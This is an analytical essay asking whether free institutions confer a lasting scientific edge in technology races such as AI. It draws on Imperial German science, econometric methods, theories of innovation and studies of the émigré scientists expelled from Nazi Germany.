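# Do liberal institutions confer a lasting scientific edge in strategic technology races?

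## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many writers on science and national power hold that free societies produce better science than dictatorships. They therefore expect free societies to win strategic technology races, in which states treat leadership in one technology, such as the atomic bomb or artificial intelligence (AI), as a matter of security. The usual evidence comes from the twentieth century. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, the United States took them in and built the bomb, and the Soviet Union ruined its genetics research by enforcing the doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. An essay in The New Atlantis repeats a remark, attributed to Churchill's military secretary, Sir Ian Jacob, that the Allies won because of their German scientists.

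Shyam Sankar's *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny* makes the same argument about the Cold War, crediting America's spy satellites and microchip to a way of innovating that rulers cannot create simply by ordering it. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox* applies the argument to AI, arguing that chips and data centres matter but the real contest is "one of political culture". In a scholarly version, *Democracy's Unique Advantage in Promoting Economic Growth* (Tang and Tang, 2018) argues that an autocrat who badly wants growth can copy a democracy's property rights and schools but not its liberty, because people who are free to challenge accepted ideas will sooner or later challenge the autocrat.

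### The components of liberal institutions

"Freedom", "democracy" and "openness" do a lot of loose work in these arguments. It helps to treat liberal institutions as a bundle of five things, which a country can have in different amounts:

- academic freedom, meaning that researchers choose their questions, publish their results and criticise accepted views without political punishment
- entry open to foreigners and minorities, who can study, take posts and start firms
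- elections with a free press
- secure property under law
- many independent funders, so that a researcher whom one university, agency or investor turns away can try another

Liberal institutions tend to occur together. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Academic Freedom Index 2025* (2025) notes that democracies still protect academic freedom much better than autocracies do. The index draws on the judgments of 2,357 experts, who rate each country on the freedom to research and teach, the exchange of findings, academic and cultural expression, the autonomy of universities and the integrity of the campus. These components are also closely related. Across 179 countries, the Academic Freedom Index (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between university autonomy and the freedom to research and teach, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. If countries mostly have all of the components or none,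 comparing countries cannot show which one contributes to a scientific edge.

Countries that had some liberal institutions but not others are especially useful test cases, and Imperial Germany (1871–1918) is a good example. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, and in principle the government needed its consent for every law and for the budget. But voters could not remove the government. The Kaiser appointed the chancellor, who did not need the confidence of a parliamentary majority, as the Bundestag's *The Empire (1871-1918)* explains.

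The philosopher Friedrich Paulsen, however, boasted in *Freedom of Teaching*, written around 1902, that German universities had become the home of free thought, while those in countries proud of their political liberty were constrained by church, state and public opinion. He quoted the American Stanley Hall, who had called the German university "the freest spot on earth". Paulsen wrote that no one would dream of prescribing what a professor should find in the natural sciences, medicine or mathematics.

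Paulsen was an interested party, and his own chapter records limits on academic freedom. Catholic theologians had to teach dogma. No professor could belong to the Social Democratic Party, and Paulsen thought that reasonable. But the case of Leo Arons bothered him. Arons was a physicist and Social Democrat who lectured at Berlin without holding a state office. The Berlin faculty saw no grounds for dismissing him, but the Prussian ministry overruled it and removed him under a law Prussia had passed in 1898 with him in mind. The authorities never used that law against anyone else. Academic freedom in the Empire was strong in the sciences, though a scientist could still lose his post over his politics.

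Germany led the world in science in the early twentieth century. *Evolution of National Nobel Prize Shares in the 20th Century* (Schmidhuber, 2010) splits each prize among its winners and keeps a running total of the shares by citizenship from 1901. Germany led that total in the sciences until 1964, apart from a tie with Britain in 1904–05. But a running total favors countries that won early. *An empirical study of the per capita yield of science Nobel prizes* (Gros, 2018) instead counts prizes per head of population, and finds that the German rate peaked around 1900. So did the rate in France, which was a parliamentary republic. Nominations reflect changes in scientific standing sooner than prizes do, because prizes often reward work done decades before. *Decline of German and rise of North-American hegemony in science* (von der Heyden, Heinze and colleagues, 2025) finds that Germany dominated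 physics and chemistry nominations from 1901 to 1933, and the United States did from 1934.

A country can therefore lead world science without a government that answers to parliament. Institutions may still have mattered, since the Empire had other parts of the bundle. Von der Heyden and colleagues follow the sociologist Joseph Ben-David in crediting Germany's rise to a decentralised system in which public universities competed and scholars could move between them. The extent of this competition is open to dispute, because appointment records in the life sciences between 1770 and 1880 show little sign that the Prussian university reforms encouraged it.

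In the same years, the United States had the opposite combination of liberal institutions, with elections, a free press and plenty of private money but insecure academic freedom. Paulsen collected complaints that a private American university had dismissed an economist for his opinions and that party politicians had driven able professors out of state universities.

The components of an open society may be separating again in the United States. American university autonomy fell from 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on the Academic Freedom Index. On the whole index, the United States is now between the bottom 30 and 40 percent of countries, near Singapore, while China is in the bottom 10 percent. The American score for liberal democracy fell by 24 percent in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st in the world, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026).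 These are expert ratings with wide margins of error, and American courts have since reversed some of the measures against universities. Still, anyone who predicts that "the open society" will win has to say which components they mean and whether the country will still have them when the race is decided.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim, the persecution claim, is that a state harms its own science when it expels, jails or silences researchers. It would count heavily against this claim if university departments that lost professors to a purge were soon publishing as much work, of the same quality, as similar departments that lost nobody. The claim does not apply to an authoritarian state that leaves its scientists alone, or to one that persecutes poets and lawyers but pays its physicists well.

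A stronger claim, the average claim, is that across many countries and fields, open societies do better science on average than closed ones. Evidence against it would be that freer countries did no better than less free ones with similar wealth, population and schooling, or that the science of several countries kept improving after they lost their freedoms. Tang and Tang make a stricter claim, that only autocracies have ever killed a key scientific innovation. One clear case of a democracy doing so would refute it.

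People usually cite China as the case against the average claim. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler must either stifle innovation by keeping tight control or risk losing the throne by loosening it. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that China's leaders escaped the dilemma by adapting. If that is right, it refutes the view that unfree states cannot innovate, but not the average claim, because, as Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* points out, a state can be capable of innovating without being better at it than a democracy.

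The strongest claim, the race claim, is that an open society will keep its lead in a particular race. This claim matters for forecasts about AI, and it does not follow from the other two. If an open society leads its closed rival in seven technologies out of ten, the average claim is true, but a bet on the open society in a randomly chosen technology still loses three times in ten. The odds may be worse in practice because a closed state can choose its field and run a targeted state programme, which concentrates people and money on one goal, even while its science as a whole stays mediocre.

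A closed rival counts against the race claim if it develops the technology first, or catches up before the lead has made any difference. A single such case disproves the claim only if "will keep its lead" means "always". If it means "probably", testing the claim requires comparing the results of many races and how long the leads lasted.

### Lead time, discovery and deployment

Lead time is the interval between one side's achievement and its rival's equivalent. If one country first builds a working device in January 2030 and its rival does so in January 2032, the lead time is two years. How much those two years matter depends on how fast the first country can use the device. The lead could be decisive if the device is ready to use at once and settles the contest. If the first country needs ten years to build factories to produce the device, its rival has eight years to build its own.

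It helps to separate a scientific edge (being first or better at producing the knowledge a technology needs) from deployment (putting the technology to wide use). Japan's rise in the later twentieth century rested heavily on deployment, as it turned technical advances into cheap, marketable goods. According to an IMF article (2025), eminent observers expected this strength to serve Japan well in the computer age, which they thought would reward perfect hardware and streamlined production. Start-ups such as Apple and Microsoft proved them wrong. The article gives much of the credit to American antitrust policy, which forced IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware and broke up the telephone company AT&T, while looser competition rules in Japan protected the big conglomerates. Both countries were democracies with secure property, so if the article is right, they differed in how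 easily newcomers could enter the market, which a comparison of "open" with "closed" societies would miss.

The same distinction can favour either side in AI. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, accept that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek caused a sensation but argue that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will keep China from leading an industrial revolution. Their argument is about deployment, so it could be correct even if Chinese laboratories caught up in research.

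### The statistical tools

Germany's prizes per head were falling well before 1933, so a plain comparison of German science before and after the expulsions would make the Nazis seem responsible for a decline that had already begun. Most of the better studies in this field are designed to avoid this kind of problem.

A natural experiment is an outside event that affects some people or fields and not others, so that researchers can compare the two almost as in a trial. Take an invented country in which a decree forces certain chemistry professors out of their jobs. Some departments lose people and some lose nobody. Their average output, in papers a year, looks like this:

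| | Before the decree | After the decree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments that lost professors | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Departments that lost nobody | 30 | 33 | +3 |

The departments that lost professors now publish 8 fewer papers a year each, while the others gained 3 over the same period, perhaps because the whole subject was growing. Without the decree, the damaged departments would presumably have gained about as much. Difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group, which gives −8 − 3 = −11. The estimated effect of the decree is a loss of 11 papers a year per department.

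This estimate assumes that, without the decree, the damaged departments would have changed as the comparison group did. If they had already been declining for years, 11 is too high. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the decree. They must also check whether the decree affected the comparison group, for instance by sending it new students.

We can judge whether a loss of 11 papers is large by comparing it with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread. If departments in this country typically differ from the average by about 10 papers, the standard deviation is 10 and the loss is 1.1 standard deviations. If the decree also reduced each department's output by 2 patents a year, and the standard deviation for patents is 4, that loss is 0.5 standard deviations. Relative to the normal spread, the loss of papers is therefore about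 twice as large as the loss of patents.

When émigrés (scientists who left because of persecution or dismissal) settle in another country, patents rise there in the fields they join. The émigrés may have caused the rise, or they may have gone where business was already booming. An instrumental variable can separate these explanations. It is a factor that changes the supposed cause, here the arrival of émigrés, and affects the outcome only through that change.

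One candidate is the list of fields the dismissed professors worked in before the decree, since they chose those fields without knowing they would have to leave. Suppose that 60 percent of the listed fields receive an émigré, compared with 10 percent of other fields, a gap of 50 percentage points. Suppose also that patents rise by 15 per listed field and by 10 per other field, a gap of 5. If émigrés account for the entire gap in patents, a field that receives one gains 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 patents.

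*German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) uses both methods on the real case. It compares how patenting by American inventors changed in the émigrés' fields with how it changed in the fields of other German chemists. As an instrument, it uses the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933.

An instrument can fail if it affects the outcome by a route other than the one being studied. If the dismissals weakened German firms in the same fields, American firms might have patented more even without the émigrés, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that increase to them. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so researchers also need to know the history. Comparing whole countries is harder still, because no decree assigns democracy to some countries and withholds it from similar ones.

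### What patents, papers and citations measure

Each of these methods requires something to count, such as patents. A patent records an invention that somebody thought worth the trouble and cost of protecting. Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* reviewed several attempts to measure the share of inventions that are patented and concluded that it is less than half, with wide variation between industries. Firms may prefer secrecy or a quick launch, as the Belgian research centre ECOOM notes. Patent counts are especially likely to miss software and internet companies. Of 170 start-ups worth a billion dollars or more in February 2018, only 41 percent held a patent, according to *Beyond Patents* in Issues in Science and Technology.

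State secrecy matters even more in a strategic race. Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) that her team studied chemists partly because chemical inventions are well suited to patents, whereas the government often classified physics research. A patent count for the 1940s would leave out much of the work that went into the atomic bomb.

Patent numbers also depend on the office that issues them. The economist Zvi Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced a fall in American patents during the 1970s to budget cuts at the Patent Office, not a decline in invention. He still considered patents a unique resource for studying technical change, which seems fair for comparisons within one industry and one patent system. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. Tang and Tang point out that most developing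 countries had no sound patent system until fairly recently. A low count in a poor autocracy may therefore reflect the lack of a working patent office as much as the lack of liberty.

Counts of scientific papers cover the basic research that patents leave out, but they count a trivial paper the same as a landmark one and leave out research that governments and companies keep secret. Citations by later papers give some idea of influence, but they take years to build up and vary with a field's size and customs. They also reflect who knows whom, which can strongly affect Nobel nominations too. Von der Heyden and colleagues report an earlier finding by the historian Elisabeth Crawford that about half of the Nobel nominations from France, Germany, Britain and the United States went to the nominator's compatriots, and more in wartime.

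If scientists favour compatriots when they cite, as they do when they nominate, a country with many researchers will rise in the citation rankings partly because its scientists cite each other. Excluding all home citations would overcorrect, though, because support from compatriots is not always favouritism. French colleagues repeatedly nominated the mathematician Henri Poincaré, and scientists in Germany, Britain, Russia, Japan and the United States nominated him too.

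## Why free institutions might help science, and why they might not

Theories of why free institutions help science predict different advantages. Some predict that open societies will lead at the frontier, where nobody has yet solved the problem. Others predict only that open societies will spread new technology faster, or avoid disasters such as Lysenko's. Rival theories explain innovation by things that have little to do with freedom, such as how far a country lags behind the leaders or how dangerous its enemies are.

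### Freedom within science

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote about science and democracy during the Second World War, when the Nazis were dividing science into "Aryan" and "non-Aryan". Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, argues that scientists hold each other to four norms:

- universalism: they judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person making it
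- "communism", in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone, so scientists must publish them
- disinterestedness: whatever a scientist's private motives, colleagues check the results and punish cheating
- organised scepticism: they examine any belief, including those that a church or government holds sacred

Universalism gives science a larger pool of talent. Merton tells how Charles II rebuked the Royal Society for trying to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who studied population statistics, and told it to admit any more such tradesmen it found. Publication lets scientists build on each other's work, and checking exposes mistakes. A state that bars a minority from its laboratories or shields a doctrine from doubt loses some of these benefits. This argument depends on academic freedom and open entry. Secure property rights partly work against it, because a patent lets an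 inventor stop others from using a finding.

Merton accepted that undemocratic states could do science, and noted that the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great all sponsored scientific academies. He asked how much of its scientific potential a society uses, which is different from how much science it produces. Suppose an open country has a potential of 60 and uses 90 percent of it, while a closed country has a potential of 100 and uses 60 percent. The closed country produces more, 60 against 54. Merton's argument therefore supports the average claim only between countries of similar size and wealth, and it supports the race claim even less.

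The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more interested in how scientists coordinate their work. In *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi 1962), he imagines a team that has to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among the helpers fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving each helper a complete set is little better, because the team then hardly outdoes its best member. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that they can see each piece someone fits and decide what to try next. A team directed by one person can be no more effective than that person. Scientists follow each other's progress by reading published results.

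This argument depends on nobody knowing in advance what research will lead to. In January 1945, a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. A few months later, the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi concluded: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

But by January 1945 an American state programme had been working on the bomb for more than two years. Nobody could have planned the discoveries that made the bomb possible, but once physicists had made them, a government could set a goal and direct people towards it. Polanyi explicitly excludes the work of industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and he accepts that scientists may devote themselves to a public task in an emergency. His argument therefore supports expecting an advantage in finding the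 next basic idea, but it applies much less to a race to build something that both sides already know is possible.

Polanyi's evidence against central planning is also thin. In 1945–46 the Royal Society drew up lists of neglected subjects to guide British universities, which almost completely ignored them. He takes this to show that a central authority cannot improve on the free choices of scientists. But the lists were only advice, so we can learn little from the episode about what happens when a government can give orders.

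Polanyi credits academic freedom with nearly all of the benefit that free institutions bring to science. He says that the number of independent funders does not matter as long as scientific opinion guides the money. A dictator could then get most of the benefit by funding physicists generously and leaving them alone. Polanyi believed that all Soviet scientific progress came from original minds choosing their own problems. That belief is hard to refute without studying how Soviet-type science worked, as the historian Loren Graham and the economist János Kornai later did.

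Merton's and Polanyi's arguments are also hard to turn into predictions about races, because rival states can read published research too. Free science in one country may speed up science everywhere, including in countries that contribute little to it. A national lead can last only if some of the advantage stays at home. Scientists' know-how might do so, since Polanyi says that nobody can fully write down the methods of science and that newcomers learn them as apprentices learn from a master. If he is right, attracting scientists is worth more than reading their papers, and open entry may matter more in a race than the freedom to publish.

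The philosopher Karl Popper put criticism at the centre of science because scientists grow attached to their theories and cannot be trusted to find their own mistakes, while their rivals will look for them eagerly. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) explains that Popper therefore thought objectivity depends more on institutions than on individual character. Critics need journals, seminars and conferences, and political institutions must keep these independent. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued that halting scientific progress would require controlling laboratories, journals, universities and the press. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued more generally that anyone who takes reason seriously must support institutions that protect the freedom to criticise.

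On this view, closed societies may make no more mistakes than open ones, but they take longer to abandon them. The clearest prediction is therefore that open societies avoid disasters. Open societies might also lead at the scientific frontier, but only if uncorrected mistakes are common enough to hold back a country's science as a whole. Economists have used patent data to test for such a lead.

Tang and Tang begin their paper with a stronger claim, which they attribute to Popper, that democratic institutions "alone" can guarantee free critical thought and the progress of science. Imperial Germany seems to count against this claim, since its scientists criticised each other freely under a government that voters could not remove. A defender could reply that this freedom was not guaranteed, because a ruler who grants academic freedom can also withdraw it. Elections and a free press would then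 matter mainly because they make academic freedom last. Popper's book does not settle how institutions should protect that freedom, and the philosopher Jeremy Shearmur complains that Popper pays too little attention to institutional questions in it.

### Rulers who fear innovation

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that a ruler may block a technology that would make the whole country richer. New technology enriches new groups and can weaken the people in power, so the ruler might not be in office to enjoy the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories in the nineteenth century.

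As an invented example, suppose that holding office is worth 100 to a ruler, or 110 if he allows a new technology.

| Ruler's situation | Chance of keeping office if he blocks | Chance if he allows | Value of blocking | Value of allowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure autocrat | 90% | 70% | 90 | 77 | Block |
| Entrenched autocrat | 99% | 97% | 99 | 106.7 | Allow |
| Politician facing close elections | 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 | Allow |
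| Insecure autocrat with a dangerous foreign enemy | 60% | 70% | 60 | 77 | Allow |

An elected politician allows a new technology because blocking it would not make re-election any likelier. A foreign threat can have the same effect on an autocrat, because a backward country might lose a war. An autocrat who is firmly in control at home and worried about a rival abroad has little reason to block anything useful, and many of the closed states that enter strategic races fit this description. The argument also applies more to the spread of technology than to its discovery, since railways and factories already existed elsewhere when the Russian and Austrian rulers resisted them.

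Tang and Tang think that the conflict between autocracy and innovation comes from every state's need for some obedience to keep order. Obedience discourages people from proposing new ideas and new ways of organising things. Democracy eases this conflict by protecting political liberty. A poor country can do without much liberty because it can grow by copying richer ones. Once there is less left to copy, it needs new ideas from its own citizens, so democracy's advantage should increase as the country gets richer.

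Tang and Tang test this on 79 countries that were not yet developed in 1970, following them until 2010. Above an income of about $489 per head, more democratic countries were more politically stable, and the gap widened with income. Stable countries also grew faster. Combining the two results, they calculate that at $8,000 per head a full democracy would grow by 1.74 percent a year and a full autocracy by 1.33 percent.

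This is weak evidence about innovation. Tang and Tang had no good data on innovation, so they used political stability as an indirect sign of it, although a country can be stable for many other reasons. They also looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, which economists often use as a rough measure of technology. Democracy's effect on productivity did not grow with income. Tang and Tang conclude that democracy's advantage is unique to stability, but one would expect more innovation to raise productivity. When they related democracy directly to growth, the association weakened as income rose, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Because they left out countries already rich in 1970, the study provides little evidence about countries at the technological frontier.

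They do cite a 2008 study by Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, which found that democracy matters more for growth nearer the technological frontier. The study attributes this effect to freedom of entry into markets, which is distinct from the liberty to challenge authority.

### Latecomers and foreign threats

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the best-known case for a strong state in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). A country that industrialises late can borrow technology that others spent decades developing. But this technology often needs large factories and a lot of capital at once, which private savers in a poor country cannot supply, so some other institution has to. In Germany large investment banks provided the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state raised it through taxes.

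Gerschenkron's argument does not depend on any of the five components of liberal institutions. It implies that latecomers with capable states can catch up quickly, but that this strength will matter less as they approach the frontier and have fewer proven models to follow. It is therefore consistent with Tang and Tang's theory. A closed state could gain on an open one for decades without showing that it can overtake it, and observers who extended the trend would wrongly predict the outcome. But a closed state may also catch up in time for the race that matters.

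The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor doubts that the form of government explains much at any stage. *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2007) tests the common belief that countries innovate more when they divide political power among many centres. Supporters of this belief argue that dividing power creates more research funders, more competition between them and better use of local knowledge. They also argue that it makes it harder for interest groups to block a technology everywhere at once. In the 1980s, for example, interest groups persuaded the US executive branch to slow AIDS research, but Congress, states and cities supported it anyway. Since countries with many centres of power usually have many sources of research money, the study also roughly tests whether independent funders matter.

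He compared some 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, using patents and scientific papers weighted by citations, and high-technology exports. With one exception, he found no relationship between decentralisation and innovation on any measure. Spain decentralised throughout the period, but its relative standing in patents hardly changed. Centralisation did not help poorer countries either, which counts somewhat against Gerschenkron. However, a government can have few checks on its power and still be bad at building industries.

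The exception was among rich countries, where a rise of 0.1 on an index of checks on government, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 33.6 percent more patent citations per head. Taylor considers this effect small, but the standard deviation of the index among rich countries was about 0.25, and a difference of that size would imply roughly twice as many citations. The sample was small and other measures of decentralisation showed no such link, so this is only a hint of an institutional advantage among the countries that compete at the frontier, where it would matter most.

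Taylor also describes democracy's influence as minor. In the minority of regressions where it was statistically significant, each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 went with 3 to 13 percent more patents or papers. Even at 3 percent a point, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would mean about 80 percent more. Taylor designed his tests to study decentralisation and warns against firm conclusions about anything else, so the tests don't establish an effect of democracy or rule out a large one.

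He found military spending more striking. He reports that a 10 percent increase was associated with 70 to 80 percent more citation-weighted patents. He measured this spending as a percentage of national product, so he probably means an increase of ten percentage points, which would be enormous. Still, the pattern led him to suggest that countries innovate to solve a security problem.

Taylor developed this idea into a theory of "creative insecurity" in his 2016 book, *The Politics of Innovation*. Without a serious foreign threat, domestic groups fight over how to divide existing wealth, and those who would lose from new technology try to stop it. Such a threat gives them a reason to put these fights aside. A 2017 review of the book, also titled *The Politics of Innovation*, quotes his definition of creative insecurity as the amount by which economic and military threats from abroad exceed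 the dangers of rivalry at home.

If Taylor is right, a strategic race reduces an open society's advantage, because the threat spurs both sides and gives a complacent autocracy a reason to reform. Acemoglu and Robinson's model leads to a similar conclusion. Taylor's theory is hard to test, however, because foreign threats and domestic rivalries have no common unit. Someone who already knows which countries innovated can too easily decide that those countries must have felt threatened. A fair test would measure both threats and rivalries before looking at which countries innovated.

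### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that people who study these contests pay too much attention to who invents first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity across the economy but take decades to do so because firms have to reorganise their work around them and find enough people who can use them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that trains many ordinary engineers and connects its universities with industry, even if a rival has the best scientists.

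Ding's cases include the decades before the First World War, when Germany excelled in chemistry but the United States became the leading economic power. He attributes the American rise largely to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering skills across many industries.

None of the five components is central to this argument, although open entry can add to the supply of engineers and help new firms adopt a technology. Ding predicts faster spread and, as a result, an economic lead. A country could lose the long contest despite a clear scientific edge, or win it without one. His argument applies less well to a weapon that changes the balance of power as soon as a state has a few, because the first working device may then matter more than a broad supply of engineers.

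### Testable predictions

| Mechanism | Component that does the work | Advantage it predicts | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open careers and shared findings | Academic freedom, open entry | Better use of talent at the frontier | Science suffers where a state excludes capable people, and gains where they settle |
| Coordination without a planner | Academic freedom | Lead in basic discovery | Central direction does most harm where nobody can foresee the next step |
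| Criticism of mistakes | Academic freedom, protected by elections and a free press | Avoidance of disasters | Closed states keep failed doctrines for longer |
| Rulers' fear of losing power | Elections | Faster spread | Insecure rulers without foreign enemies block the most |
| Liberty to propose new ideas | Elections and a free press | Lead at the frontier | Democracy's advantage in innovation grows as countries get richer |
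| State-led catching up | None | Fast catching up by latecomers | Rapid gains that slow near the frontier |
| Foreign threat | None | Lead for the most threatened country, open or closed | Innovation rises when threats from abroad outweigh rivalries at home |
| Broad engineering skills | None, though open entry may help | Faster spread | Economic leadership follows wide adoption more closely than first invention |

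## Scientists expelled from Nazi Germany: measured losses and gains

The Nazi dismissals of 1933 offer a rare chance to measure both what a state loses by expelling capable researchers and what other countries gain by admitting them. The government dismissed researchers for their ancestry and politics, not the quality of their research, and some departments and fields lost many people while others lost none.

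### The law of 7 April 1933

The Nazis passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service 67 days after taking power. It forced civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors, to retire. One Jewish grandparent was enough for the law to apply, so baptised Christians lost their posts too. The law spared people who had been civil servants since August 1914, who had fought at the front in the First World War, or who had lost a father or son in it. Most of those it spared lost their posts after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935. The physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, could have stayed in 1933 but resigned in protest ten days after the law passed.

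*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,370 academics of Jewish origin, in subjects from art history to physics, who lost their posts. By 1939, about 20 percent of all German academics had lost theirs.

The economist Fabian Waldinger has studied the sciences in the most detail. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), he found that the Nazis dismissed 15.0 percent of physicists, 14.1 percent of chemists and 18.7 percent of mathematicians. The dismissed physicists had received 64 percent of the citations in their field. They therefore averaged about ten times as many citations as the physicists who stayed, although a few famous physicists can raise such an average greatly.

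Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) give a slightly different count for chemistry in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, the manuscript of their 2014 article on American patents. They include Austria, which Germany annexed in 1938, and find that 93 of 535 chemists, or 17.4 percent, had lost their posts by 1941. Of the 93, 87 percent were Jewish, and most of the others had a Jewish spouse.

### What German science lost

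Waldinger's 2010 study, *Quality Matters*, found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when the Nazis expelled professors from their departments.

In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that the remaining professors suffered from losing colleagues to learn from and argue with. Even those who lost very eminent colleagues kept up with scientists who had lost nobody.

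This result is about people who worked in the same place, but not necessarily together. Moser and colleagues cite later research showing that life scientists benefited greatly from collaborating with prominent researchers. But Becker and colleagues note that German professors of this period seldom wrote papers with each other, so most of those who stayed had few collaborators to lose.

For the 2016 study, Waldinger followed whole departments until 1980 and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the effect persisted. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not persist. The working paper, Waldinger (2012), gave nearly the same estimates, 0.21 and 0.05.

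People therefore mattered about four times as much as buildings, at least at first. The ratio may not hold for modern research that depends on very expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators.

The affected departments declined even though the professors who stayed did not. According to Moser and colleagues' summary of Waldinger's findings, this was because the departments' later hires were weaker. Losing a star did the most damage because stars attract other successful scientists, so a department that lost one in 1933 also lost people who would have joined it in 1940 or 1950.

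A manuscript of the 2016 study reports that top publications fell by 33.5 percent in affected departments. The published abstract gives the results only in standard deviations, so 33.5 percent is best treated as a working-paper figure. It comes from comparing German departments with one another, so it does not measure how much German science declined as a whole. It could overstate the national loss, because a strong young physicist who took a post at an undamaged department instead of a ruined one would widen the gap between the two without any further loss to Germany. But the Nazis also harmed departments that lost nobody, for instance by cutting them off from foreign colleagues. The comparison leaves out any harm that all departments suffered equally, so the figure could also understate the loss.

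Even so, this is strong evidence for the persecution claim, because the damaged departments had still not caught up with the others decades later.

### Who escaped, and where they went

Other countries could gain from Germany's dismissals only if the scientists managed to get out and find work. Becker and colleagues traced 1,327 of the academics on their list. Of these, 74 percent had emigrated by January 1939 and 81 percent by January 1945, compared with 31 and 51 percent of German Jews in general. The Nazis murdered 6 percent of the academics or drove them to their deaths.

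Reputation helped academics escape. Those in the top tenth of their subject by reputation, measured by entries in reference works published before 1933, were 11.5 percentage points more likely to have left by 1939 than those in the bottom half. The number of papers they had recently published made no clear difference. Being born abroad or having worked abroad also helped.

Knowing someone who had already left also helped scientists find posts abroad. The mathematician Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He found his former colleague Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky and later brought him to New York. Dozens of other mathematicians wrote to Courant for help.

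Well-connected academics might have escaped anyway, so Becker and colleagues used the exemptions in the 1933 law as an instrument to isolate the effect of such contacts. Whether a colleague lost his post in 1933 or in 1935 depended largely on his war record, which was unrelated to how employable his friends were. Colleagues who lost their posts early also tended to emigrate early. Ten more contacts among these early émigrés raised an academic's chance of leaving by 1939 by about 5 percentage points, and by nearly 14 points among those still in Germany at the start of 1935.

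Early émigrés also influenced where their colleagues went. Contacts in Britain or the United States made scientists more likely to go to one of those two countries and less likely to go anywhere else. A country that let in a few scientists early was therefore likely to attract more.

In 1945, 473 of the academics were in the United States and 246 in Britain. But between 1934 and 1945, one of the universities that took in the most was in Turkey, which was a one-party state throughout. Istanbul took in 51 academics in those years, compared with 57 at Cambridge and 44 at Oxford.

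### The gain in American chemistry

Of the 93 chemists who lost their posts, 26 went on to work in the United States and another 26 in Britain. To find out whether the American group made other inventors in the United States more productive, Moser and colleagues searched for every American patent that the 535 German and Austrian chemists received between 1920 and 1970. The 946 patents fell into 166 of the patent office's technology classes, which they treated as research fields. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these fields. The remaining 106, which had patents only by other German chemists, served as the comparison group.

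They then counted patents by American inventors in all 166 fields, leaving out the émigrés' own. The averages per field and year were:

| | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 fields with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 fields with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference-in-differences is 138.0 − 30.2 = 107.8 extra patents per field per year. A regression that allows for lasting differences between fields and for changes common to all of them gives 105.2. The estimate falls to 91.7 after adjusting for patents by foreigners from countries that received no dismissed chemists, which should reflect scientific breakthroughs unrelated to the refugees. Adjusting for the age of each field lowers it to 84.8. Adjusting for agreements between firms to pool their patents, which can discourage invention, lowers it to 75.4.

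The increase of 75.4 patents a year is 31 percent of the comparison fields' average of 240.9 over the whole period. The 31 percent figure is the study's main result, and Moser and colleagues kept it in the published article. Compared with the émigré fields' own average before 1933, the same increase would be about 50 percent.

The émigrés may still have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Their fields were on average four years younger than the others, and young fields often grow faster. The instrument, which is the 48 fields where dismissed chemists already held American patents before 1933, is less open to this objection because those fields were almost exactly as old as the rest.

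After 1933, American inventors' annual patents in these fields rose by 57.8 relative to other fields. These fields were also 33.9 percentage points more likely than others to include a patent by an émigré. If the émigrés account for the whole difference, their effect in a field was 57.8 ÷ 0.339, or about 170 patents a year, which is 71 percent of 240.9.

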